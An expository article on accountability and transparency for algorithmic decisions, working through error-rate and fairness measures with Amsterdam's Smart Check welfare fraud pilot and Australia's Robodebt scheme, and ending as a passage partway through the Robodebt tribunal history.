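# Information transparency and accountability for automated decisions

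## What transparency and accountability mean, and what links them

Transparency is the availability of information about an organisation's conduct to people who took no part in it. Accountability is a relationship in which a person or organisation must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it. Laws on automated decisions tend to require both. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, requires organisations to keep records of how they process personal data and to give those records to regulators on request. Such rules are based on the expectation that information about a system will improve the judgment of the people accountable for it and lead them to act. This happens in some cases but not others, and scholars of public administration, regulation and computing disagree about why.

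An automated decision is one that software makes, or shapes enough to change the result. For example, a bank's software may refuse a loan by itself, or may give a loan officer a score that the officer nearly always follows. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) also includes both software that replaces a human decision and software that informs one, and notes that public bodies mostly use it to inform their officials. Anyone who examines such a decision therefore has to find out how the software reached its output and what the official did with it. Some organisations appoint a human overseer, who reviews the output and can correct or reject it, and the overseer's conduct then needs explaining too.

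### Actors, forums and principals

The word accountability began in bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens traces it to Norman England, where William I in 1085 required property holders to give a count of what they owned. Today it is mostly authorities who owe an account to others. Bovens thought the word had become a vague synonym for good government, so he proposed a narrow definition that can be checked against real cases. Under this definition, an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) applied this definition to automated decisions, as Busuioc had done before them.

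Bovens wrote "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen in many countries, have no formal power to punish but still obtain redress. He insists, however, that some consequence must be possible, even if none follows. Otherwise, an organisation is only providing information without committing itself to anything. For the same reason, he does not accept transparency as a form of accountability. When a company posts its error rates on a website, it is not reporting to any particular forum, so nobody has a duty to read them and the company has no duty to answer questions about them. Where a forum does exist, transparency gives it information to use.

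A bank's head of consumer lending who lets a credit-scoring model choose borrowers, and must answer for the results, is an accountable principal. The model is her agent, a term for whoever or whatever acts on a principal's behalf. (The term "AI agent" is narrower and means an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as browsing, writing code or sending messages, with little supervision.) She is also an agent of the board, which gives her her powers and must in turn explain itself to the banking regulator. Bovens finds the same chain in parliamentary government, where voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to civil servants, and everyone in between is both actor and forum.

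The bank's chain has a credit model at the bottom, rather than a civil servant who can justify himself when the minister asks. The model can leave a record of its scores, but it cannot owe anyone an explanation or suffer a penalty, so Busuioc places the responsibility on the people who supply, buy and use such systems. The lending manager has to put together the justification herself from whatever information she can get.

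A forum need not be a principal. A court that hears a rejected applicant's discrimination claim against the bank is a forum, though it never delegated anything to the bank. Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of forum: political (parliaments, parties, voters, the press), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen), professional (peers and disciplinary tribunals) and social (interest groups and clients). He leaves open whether social groups count as forums, since they often cannot pass judgment or impose consequences. Different forums want different information and apply different standards, which he calls the problem of many eyes.

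Forums face the problem of many hands, where so many people have contributed to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what. The usual solution is hierarchical, with the person at the top answering to the outside world for everything and then questioning her subordinates. Automated decisions also involve people from other organisations. EU law distinguishes the provider, which supplies an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, points out that partnerships between governments and software firms spread the relevant choices across several bodies, and that the firms can cite trade secrecy when asked about the choices they made.

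### What there is to know about a loan

In Bovens's account, an actor may give its forum data about tasks, outcomes or procedures. The matching terms for automated decisions are action, outcome and process information, and a bank's lending model can illustrate all three. Action information concerns what the agent did, apart from what came of it, such as the model's refusal of a certain application on 3 March. Outcome information concerns what decisions led to, such as the share of approved borrowers who later defaulted, the number of complaints, or the number of refusals that staff reversed on appeal. Process information concerns how the model works: its data, rules and code, and any explanation the bank offers of them. The economist Andrea Prat likewise distinguishes between an agent's action and its consequence.

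None of these can replace the others. A manager can read every line of the code and still not know how many good borrowers the model rejected, while the default figures alone do not show what to change.

Much outcome information consists of counts of errors. A false positive is a case that a system flags wrongly, and a false negative is a case that it should have flagged but did not. Suppose that the bank's model screens 1,000 applicants and flags 200 of them as likely to default. Of those 200, 120 would have defaulted and 80 would have repaid, which makes 80 false positives. Of the 800 whom the model passes, 40 default, which makes 40 false negatives. The model was therefore wrong in 12 per cent of all cases (120 of 1,000). But 40 per cent of its flags were wrong (80 of 200), and it turned away just under 10 per cent of the good borrowers (80 of 840) and missed 25 per cent of the bad ones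 (40 of 160). A board that sees only one of these percentages may think the model careful or reckless, depending on which one the manager picked.

An error profile is how a system's errors are distributed across error types and groups of people. A second model with 40 false positives and 80 false negatives would have the same overall error rate of 12 per cent, but more of its errors would harm the bank and fewer would harm the applicants. If most of the wrongly flagged applicants lived in one part of the city, the totals would not show it. Modellers partly choose this profile. When the cases of interest are rare, as with tax evasion or fraud, de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, tells modellers to weight false negatives more heavily than false positives, because a model that flagged almost nobody would otherwise look accurate.

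The bank also learns more about one kind of error than the other. Defaults show up in its accounts without any effort. But a creditworthy applicant whom the model refused never gets the chance to repay, so the bank learns almost nothing about the 80 false positives unless it lends to some flagged applicants as a trial. Its outcome information can be perfectly accurate and still cover only the errors that cost it money.

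### From a record to a changed decision

The fullest work on how information leads to action comes from outside computing. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen policies under which governments make companies or public bodies publish specific facts, such as nutrition labels, school report cards and corporate accounts. They began as sceptics and ended as what they call pragmatists, because some of the policies were costly failures and others plainly worked. The policies that worked gave users information they could act on.

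*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes how disclosure can change an organisation's behaviour through an "action cycle". The organisation publishes new information. Users take it into account and change what they buy, where they invest or how they vote. The organisation notices the change and alters its practices. The cycle works only if the information becomes "embedded" in the decisions of both users and the organisation. It must reach users at a time, in a place and in a form that suit the way they already make choices, and the organisation's managers must already watch for users' responses. In the paper's terms, a disclosure rule has effects if it changes anyone's behaviour, but it is effective only if the change significantly serves the rule's purpose.

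The action cycle was a theory of consumers and markets. Inside an organisation the first user of the information is the accountable principal, and the pressure to respond comes from a forum more than from customers. With those changes, the path from record to action has six steps:

1. Someone records the outcome.
2. The record reaches the accountable principal.
3. The principal understands it.
4. The principal is able to act on it.
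5. The principal acts.
6. A forum checks what the principal did.

Any step can fail even when all the earlier ones have succeeded, and a single policy can fail at several steps. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and it urged public disclosure of serious errors so that hospitals would compete on safety. Fung and colleagues found that the state disclosure systems had so far not worked. Errors were poorly recorded because few people are present when they happen, and because telling an error from an unlucky outcome can take an expert investigation. Some of what officials did record, such as disciplinary actions against doctors, stayed scattered in county courthouses. Where hospital report cards existed, most patients ignored them and kept asking their doctors, families and friends. Patients who did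 read them often had little choice of hospital because of their location and insurance.

The fourth step is easy to overlook because information can be prompt, public and simple and still fail there. Fung, Graham and Weil cite the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002. Everyone could see the colour, but when it changed, millions of people had no idea what to do differently.

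Recording also changes what it records, even though it seems the most mechanical of the six. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) distinguish between records from a system, such as logs of what it did, and records about a system, such as risk assessments, test results and training manuals. Software can write logs by itself, but only a person can write down the reason for a choice. Organisations therefore rearrange work so that it produces suitable records, and staff begin to work with the record in mind. The researchers surveyed 100 practitioners and found widespread record-keeping, tension between what organisations wanted recorded for themselves and what outside rules demanded, and employees who resisted the practices. A survey like this can show that employees resist, but it can hardly show how much their resistance distorts the records that a manager or regulator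 reads.

For the lending manager, embedding would mean getting relevant figures when she sets the model's cut-off score. Suppose she resets it every quarter. Figures on defaults and reversed refusals, broken down by score, are likely to affect the cut-off if she gets them the week she resets it, but probably not if they appear in an annual compliance report.

### Whether seeing a system is a way of governing it

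The American lawyer Louis Brandeis made the classic case for visibility in 1914, when he wrote that "sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants". Part of the argument is about correction, because the more people can inspect a system, the more likely it is that one of them will find the fault. The other part is about deterrence. An organisation that knows others may look will fix problems beforehand, so disclosure can work even if nobody reads what is disclosed. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cites research on American chemical companies that had to publish their toxic emissions, some of which took steps to cut them before the public or the press had reacted. Studies of water suppliers that had to disclose contaminants found the same.

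This evidence answers the common complaint that nobody reads disclosures. But according to Fung and colleagues, the toxic-emissions rule also led some manufacturers to make only "paper" changes in how they estimated or defined their releases, and some may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps more toxic. People who expect an inspection improve what will be measured. Disclosure also deters bad practices only when organisations fear how others will respond, and the chemical companies had neighbours, newspapers and regulators to worry about. Even *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores developers of large general-purpose AI models on how much they disclose, concedes that organisations often keep their bad practices unless public movements or governments press them to change.

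It supports that concession by citing, among others, the best-known critique of transparency for algorithms, Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018). Ananny and Crawford observe that people tend to treat seeing a system as equivalent to knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They reject both inferences and list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. The most basic is that a person can look inside a system and learn nothing. Another, as described in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025), is that the ideal assumes a system doesn't change while people observe it. If a bank retrains its model every month but publishes the code once a year, the published code describes a model the bank no longer uses. The model is also only part of the system. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people, data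 and institutions that surround the software, rather than only into it.

Disclosure can also do harm. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), drawing on Ananny and Crawford and other critics, warns that information without understanding may give people a false sense of power, and that organisations can use it to push responsibility onto users or even to hide things. Murray-Rust and his co-authors describe how an organisation can hide an item of interest by releasing so much data that nobody can find it. They borrow the term "nominal transparency" from David Heald, who has written on transparency in government, to describe openness towards people who cannot use what they receive. These criticisms give strong reason to doubt that visibility is enough, but they do not show that a forum would do better with less of it.

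De Laat accepts much of the criticism and asks who should receive the information. He starts from total transparency, with data, model and use all open to the public, and tests it against four objections. Published datasets would leak private information. Published models would invite gaming. A consumer who learns that using credit cards counts against a loan application, for example, could get rid of the cards. Companies would lose a competitive advantage. And many models are so complex that publishing them would explain little, even to experts.

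In discussing gaming, he distinguishes criteria that are themselves the goal from criteria that are only proxies for it. Publishing the first kind tends to improve behaviour. When a website ranks hotels by cleanliness and publishes the formula, for example, hotels respond by cleaning their rooms. Publishing proxies tends to make the system less reliable. A credit model predicts repayment from signs that correlate with it, and an applicant can change those signs without becoming any likelier to repay.

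De Laat concludes from these objections that, at least for now, only oversight bodies should get full transparency. They would inspect data and models under a duty of secrecy, while affected individuals would receive an explanation of the decision about them. To answer the fourth objection, he wants modellers to prefer methods that people can interpret, even if these are somewhat less accurate. In Bovens's terms, the proposal gives up the general audience and keeps the forum. This is sensible if the forum is competent and willing, but the public has little means of finding out whether it is.

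In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that technical disclosure gives power mainly to AI experts from private companies, on whom officials and citizens then depend. Smith notes that an explanation given to one person can account for a refused benefit but leave out the biased data or the vendor's interests behind the refusal. Pamuk would have governments justify the system as a whole, in language the public can follow and against standards set through politics. They would have to explain who gains from the system, who bears its burdens, and who chose that distribution. A parliament or an electorate could then judge the justification, though an auditor would still need the data to check whether it was true.

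Hoepman (2018), in *Transparency is the perfect cover-up (if the sun does not shine)*, argues that information about a decision is useless without the power to challenge it. Even when an improper decision has come to light and the person it wronged understands it, she may be unable to do anything. One individual is a minor irritation to a large organisation, she needs a law that gives her grounds for a challenge, and the appeal may take more effort than it is worth. Hoepman grants that decision-makers who must be transparent behave more diligently most of the time, so "useless" is too strong by his own account. His argument still supports the narrower claim that disclosure by itself gives the affected person no remedy.

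A rejected loan applicant has a strong reason to contest the model but almost no power over it. The lending manager, as the accountable principal, can change the cut-off or switch the model off at any time, but she may have no reason to, especially if the errors fall on people who never become customers. A forum that hears from the applicant and can impose consequences on the manager would give her a reason to act on the applicant's objections.

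Defenders of transparency can reply that much of this criticism blames disclosure for failures at later stages of accountability. Providing information is only the first stage. If a regulator receives figures that show serious harm and does nothing, the figures have still served their purpose, and the remedy is a stronger regulator. Less disclosure would only have made the harm harder to find. This reply succeeds against critics who argue that publication is pointless because it changed nothing.

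The reply does not cover every case. When nobody recorded the errors, or the account of them was unreadable, the information itself was at fault, and a stronger forum could have done little except demand better information. The reply also treats disclosure and scrutiny as independent, so that more of one never means less of the other. The warning about a false sense of power suggests otherwise. A legislature that has passed a publication rule may believe it has dealt with the problem, and may leave the regulator without staff or powers. Whether that happens depends on the particular institutions, and has to be judged by what their officials did once they had the information.

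## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: officials saw the results and stopped it

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam designed, tested and abandoned Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Officials measured its errors before and during a live pilot, and the alderman in charge ended the project when the city could not rule out discrimination. Outsiders can rarely follow a case like this. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of systems that governments use. But when the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports requested Smart Check's code and documents in January 2023, Amsterdam provided them immediately.

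When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article Lighthouse produced with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted software to take over the caseworker's first screening. Its internal documents defined success as fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, no bias against vulnerable groups, and better results than the caseworkers'.

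Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 were flagged and went to an investigator, but a flag did not itself lead to a refusal. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government software, one employee would check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate, and a third, from another department, would decide.

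### Four measures of one model

Lighthouse published the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. "Sound" here means that an application did not warrant investigation.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 100 applicants | 34.58 | 53.04 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 100 applicants (false positive share) | 13.70 | 17.68 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
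| Wrong flags as a share of sound applications (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Out of 100 Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 35, of whom 14 had sent in sound applications. Out of 100 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 53, of whom 18 had sent in sound applications. A critic could accurately point out that a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application had a 44 per cent chance of being flagged, against 26 per cent for a Dutch one. A defender could answer, also accurately, that flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct, and argue that the model was if anything too suspicious of the Dutch.

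The measures conflict because the two groups had different base rates, meaning different shares of applications that were worth investigating. In the table, wrong flags for Dutch applicants amount to 13.70 per 100 applications and 25.86 per cent of sound applications, so about 53 in every 100 applications were sound and 47 were worth investigating. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants gives 40 sound and 60 worth investigating.

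Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, and TPR the share of applications worth investigating that the model flags. Then, in each group:

wrong flags ÷ right flags = (FPR ÷ TPR) × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

The left side determines the false discovery rate. If FPR and TPR are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the false discovery rates must differ. If the city had applied the Dutch rates to non-Dutch applicants, it would have wrongly flagged 25.86 per cent of their sound applications and correctly flagged 44 per cent of those worth investigating. Per 100 non-Dutch applicants, that is 10.4 wrong flags and 26.5 right ones. Flags would have been wrong 28 per cent of the time for non-Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for Dutch ones, a wider gap than the original. The city could also have closed that gap, but only with a model that caught about 27 per cent of the non-Dutch applications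 worth investigating and 44 per cent of the Dutch ones.

A more accurate model can improve on several measures of bias at once, so Lighthouse overstates the problem by comparing it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which less bias on one measure always means more on another. But if base rates differ between groups, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot have the same false positive rate, true positive rate and false discovery rate for each group.

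Amsterdam therefore had to choose between the measures. It chose the false positive share because it wanted every group to bear the burden of needless investigations equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that rate a measure of the model's efficiency more than of its effect on vulnerable groups. Even with 13.70 wrong flags per 100 in both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, against 26 per cent for a Dutch one, because fewer non-Dutch applications were sound. Another Amsterdam team, whose model selected addresses for investigation, chose equal false positive rates instead, according to its notes on Openresearch.amsterdam. None of these measures can determine whether a difference is justified, as Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied the question for the Netherlands Institute for Human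 Rights, points out in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*.

The base rates are open to doubt because, as the city admitted, the label "investigation-worthy" left room for subjective judgment. If staff applied it too readily to non-Dutch applicants, their bias would account for part of the difference between 47 and 60 per cent and make the model look more accurate than it was.

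The journalists' data also has limits. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse sent its tests to city staff, who ran them and returned totals. The reporters had to trust those totals, though they saw no sign of tampering and found that most results matched the city's unpublished reports. More worryingly, the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the corrected model differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

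### From the first test to the live pilot

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. In a "pre-pilot" in May 2022, its analysts tested the first version on applications from the preceding year. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones, and people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

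The analysts also measured the caseworkers' errors, which is less usual. They found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. A non-Western applicant's case counted for less if investigators had judged it worth investigating, and for more if they had not. The team did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the statistical link between non-Western nationality and suspicion, including any link through other inputs. The corrected model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, but the gap between their false discovery rates grew. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also grew, which the city did not notice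 because its bias analysis did not cover parenthood.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to the whole idea of the model. Its members persuaded the team to drop age and some other inputs, but in March 2022 they advised the city to stop the project. They argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, and it went ahead. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

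Lighthouse reports that the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the city says it started in April. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The bias reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Investigations rose, although the city had built the model to reduce them. Flagged applications were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those caseworkers had picked before.

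The mix of training cases plausibly explains the rise in investigations. More than half of them were "investigation-worthy", but in ordinary work caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on so many suspect cases will tend to score everyone too high, and Lighthouse thinks a threshold above 0.56 could easily have fixed this. Lighthouse has no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias.

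Chance may have contributed. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women, a gap of about 22 per cent. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15 per cent of the time. A pilot of this size could detect a very large bias but could hardly prove that the model had none.

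### Errors that only an investigation reveals

Amsterdam's figures on wrong flags were fairly reliable, because an investigator checked each flagged application and recorded the findings. If the model passed an application that deserved investigation, usually nobody found out. Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when the true answer is known only for the cases selected for checking. Banks have the same problem in reverse, because they don't learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

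The problem affects some measures more than others. In the Amsterdam data, a "true negative" was an application that the model did not flag and no caseworker thought worth pursuing. That is a weaker standard than investigating an application and finding it sound. The false positive rate depends on how many unflagged applications were sound, so it depends partly on the caseworkers' opinion. The false positive share and the false discovery rate can be calculated from just the results for flagged applications and a count of applicants. Amsterdam chose the false positive share on moral grounds, but it was also one of the measures the city was best able to check.

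Selective labels distort training too. If caseworkers used to investigate one group on weaker grounds than another, the model learns from a skewed sample of both. The usual remedy is to check some people at random. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports found that about half the people in the training data for the city's welfare fraud model had broken a rule, deliberately or not, compared with 21 per cent of recipients whom the city had picked at random. The training data also included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880, yet age affected the score more than any other input.

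Before the live pilot, the city could compare the model's errors with those of its caseworkers. It could not do this during the pilot because, according to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the old screening, so there were no current caseworker errors. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications. The city's register entry suggests that both accounts could be true, since employees checked the flagged applications and could still refer unflagged ones. But an employee who already knows the model's result is not making an independent judgment. For a fair comparison, the city would have had to let caseworkers screen the same applications without seeing the scores, or divide applicants between the two methods at random. It would also have had to investigate a few applications that neither method had picked.

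Accounts of the pilot conflict. According to a project history on the city-hosted site Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared in the final evaluation to perform better than the old method and produce fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse found more investigations, no real gain in accuracy and a reversed bias. The accounts may differ because no caseworkers screened the same people in the same months. Any claim that the model did better or worse therefore depends on the earlier period chosen for comparison.

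### Why Amsterdam stopped when others had not looked

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023. He did not have to decide which account was right, because the project required that the model not discriminate, even unintentionally, and the city could not say with certainty that it met this condition. In April 2024 the city council, to which he was accountable, reviewed the evaluation and agreed.

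The condition required proof in the model's favour, so an inconclusive result was enough to end it. The city had also put in writing beforehand that it wanted fewer investigations, so nobody could present an increase as a sign that the model was thorough. The analysts had chosen their measure of fairness before the pilot, which made it harder to switch to a more favourable one afterwards.

Stopping also cost the city little. It had run the model for only a few months and estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It gave up projected savings of €2.4 million a year, but those depended on a model that worked. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the team wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model, but they could not continue without the alderman.

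A more sceptical explanation is that he feared a scandal. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, many of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the national government resigned over it in 2021. Reporters already had the documents by the time of the announcement, and a few weeks earlier De Zwart had formally advised the city to stop. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that officials ended the project as political pressure mounted. Groot Wassink later said other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased model.

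The order of events suggests that the pilot results mattered, although one case cannot separate their effect from that of the pressure on the city. The Participation Council made much the same objections in March 2022, when the childcare affair was still recent, and the city carried on. It stopped only after it had pilot results that its critics could cite.

Rotterdam was already using a model when the same national scandal broke. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients on 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year. The model's code included a script to test whether it picked out certain groups too often, but the city told Lighthouse that it had never used the script. The city also said that its own later assessments had found bias, that it had changed the inputs four times, and that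 it suspended the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias. By then it had been using the model to choose whom to investigate for years. In 2021 *gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms and that the city did not evaluate whether they outperformed older methods.

The French family benefits agency, CNAF, was better placed than either city to measure its errors. It has scored recipients since 2010 and now covers more than 13 million households. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, CNAF trained its models on households it had investigated at random, which largely avoids selective labels. It knew that 35 per cent of the households its current model flagged had to repay money, and that in 17 per cent of the investigations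 the agency owed the household money. Yet its director confirmed to Le Monde in 2023 that it had never audited any of its models for bias. CNAF defended its inputs as statistically sound and free of discriminatory intent, but neither point shows which groups bear the errors. Lighthouse could not determine this because it had no outcomes broken down by group.

CNAF examined the question only after outsiders pressed it. Fifteen organisations took the agency to France's highest administrative court in 2024, and the number had grown to 25 by January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The trade union Solidaires, one of the litigants, says that an internal CNAF study from 2025 acknowledged discriminatory effects. That is an opponent's reading of the study, which La Quadrature du Net told the court covered both the old model and its replacement.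 CNAF published the replacement and has used it to score people since January 2026.

Amsterdam acted less decisively on bias among its own staff. When the pilot ended, the city went back to using caseworkers, even though its analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that this too was a decision to use a biased process. Officials had outcome information on both methods but had set a condition only for the software. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

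## Robodebt: warnings that were withheld, distorted or not acted on

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used software to demand money back from welfare recipients. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, took more than A$750 million from about 381,000 people. Amsterdam's officials stopped Smart Check within months of its live pilot, whereas the Australian government used Robodebt's method for about four years, even though officials had legal advice against it before the scheme began. Two inquiries have since traced who knew what. The first was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported on them in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

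### How averaging creates a debt

Under Australian law, welfare payments depend on the recipient's income in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had recipients' fortnightly income reports, while the tax office had their wages for the whole year. The Robodebt software divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with each fortnightly report. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain. Anyone who could not show that the original report was right received a demand for repayment.

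Take a casual worker who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. She correctly reports no income during the 13 fortnights on benefits, so she is entitled to the full $600. The software sees $26,000 for the year and assumes $1,000 in every fortnight:

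assumed entitlement = 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = $200

supposed debt = 13 × (600 − 200) = $5,200

She owes nothing. But somebody who really earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it while on benefits would owe exactly $5,200, even though both have the same yearly earnings. The department can therefore treat an average as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of a debt.

Human Services had used averages before, as a last resort when a compliance officer had checked all the available sources and still could not establish someone's income. It could carry out fewer than 30,000 such investigations a year. The new scheme was to make about 867,000 "interventions" over three years, which was possible only if the software applied the average by default to people who did not reply. In the 2015 pilot, 60 per cent of people did not reply.

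### The 2014 advice and the 2015 Cabinet submission

In December 2014, lawyers at Social Services, the department responsible for welfare law and policy, advised that the legislation did not support calculating fortnightly entitlements from annual tax data. Social Services passed the objection to Human Services, which sent a brief to Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, on 12 February 2015. According to the Royal Commission, the brief acknowledged that averaging would need a change in the law and was likely to misstate people's fortnightly income. Morrison authorised the departments to develop the proposal.

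On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told Malisa Golightly, a senior official at Human Services, that the way income was calculated could not change without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, a general manager under Golightly, met two of Wilson's officials and, as he later admitted, told them there would be no averaging. He then took averaging out of the draft Cabinet submission and added a sentence saying that the new approach would not change how income was assessed. The projected savings of about $1.2 billion stayed in, although they depended on averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, as one of 51 from the portfolio. The submission mentioned neither averaging nor the legal objection.

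Withnell's assurance seems to have deceived Wilson but not her staff. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation, led by Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour, found that officials below Wilson understood that averaging remained and kept warning Human Services into March. Shortly before the committee met, these officials or someone more senior gave way to Human Services' argument that averaging for people who did not reply was the same in principle as the old practice of averaging as a last resort. Nobody obtained new legal advice or wrote down why the old advice no longer applied.

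Later warnings stopped at the same level. In July 2015 staff wrote in a draft brief for the head of Human Services that most people in the pilot had not responded and that the department was raising debts from the tax data. Golightly decided not to send it. Late that year Murray Kimber, one of the officials who had met Withnell, asked Wilson whether to raise concerns with the minister. By her own account she said no, because "the Government wants to do it".

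### The Ombudsman's inquiry

By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. Human Services paused the system in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. Wilson knew by 15 January that Human Services was averaging. She asked her department's lawyers for fresh advice, and on 24 January they told her averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission later found this advice wrong and said pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

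On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had on averaging. On the morning of 23 February staff drafted a reply that referred to both the 2014 and the 2017 advice. Someone removed the reference to the 2014 advice before the reply went out that afternoon. The Ombudsman's staff had a copy of the ministerial brief, which mentioned the need for legislation, so they asked again. On 1 March Social Services sent the 2014 advice and said, incorrectly, that Human Services had since adjusted the proposal to meet its concerns.

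In an appendix to their draft report of 10 March, the Ombudsman's staff nevertheless described the averaging process in detail and concluded that no statute authorised it. The report published a month later omitted the appendix, for reasons that Kilgour calls unexplained. It said that the debts were accurate given the information Human Services had when it raised them, which was true only in the sense that the software had done the arithmetic correctly.

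The Canberra Times reported that the Royal Commission found the inquiry "did more harm than good" because it gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". The commission criticised the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, for leaving out the draft text on legality.

How much the concealment contributed is debatable. The Royal Commission believed that Social Services had withheld its 2014 instructions to its lawyers because it wanted to hide that the proposal had not changed. Kilgour thought this had made little difference, since the draft appendix showed that the Ombudsman's staff understood the scheme. Human Services had also withheld information. Louise Macleod, a senior official in the Ombudsman's office, told the Royal Commission that she had never seen several documents it showed her, including emails warning of possible illegality (The New Daily, 2023). Those emails might have made it harder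 for Glenn to avoid the legal question, but his staff had already answered it, and he could have published their answer.

Human Services resumed the scheme after the report. The Australian Government says in its response to the Royal Commission that most of the people affected were targeted after early 2017, and cites 681,292 reviews from then on.

### Tribunal rulings and the end of the scheme

Recipients could also challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaging could not establish that a debt existed or how large it was. At best, he wrote, it raised enough doubt to justify further enquiries. A lawyer at Human Services recommended accepting the ruling, and an internal summary predicted that the tribunal's next tier "would not decide differently".

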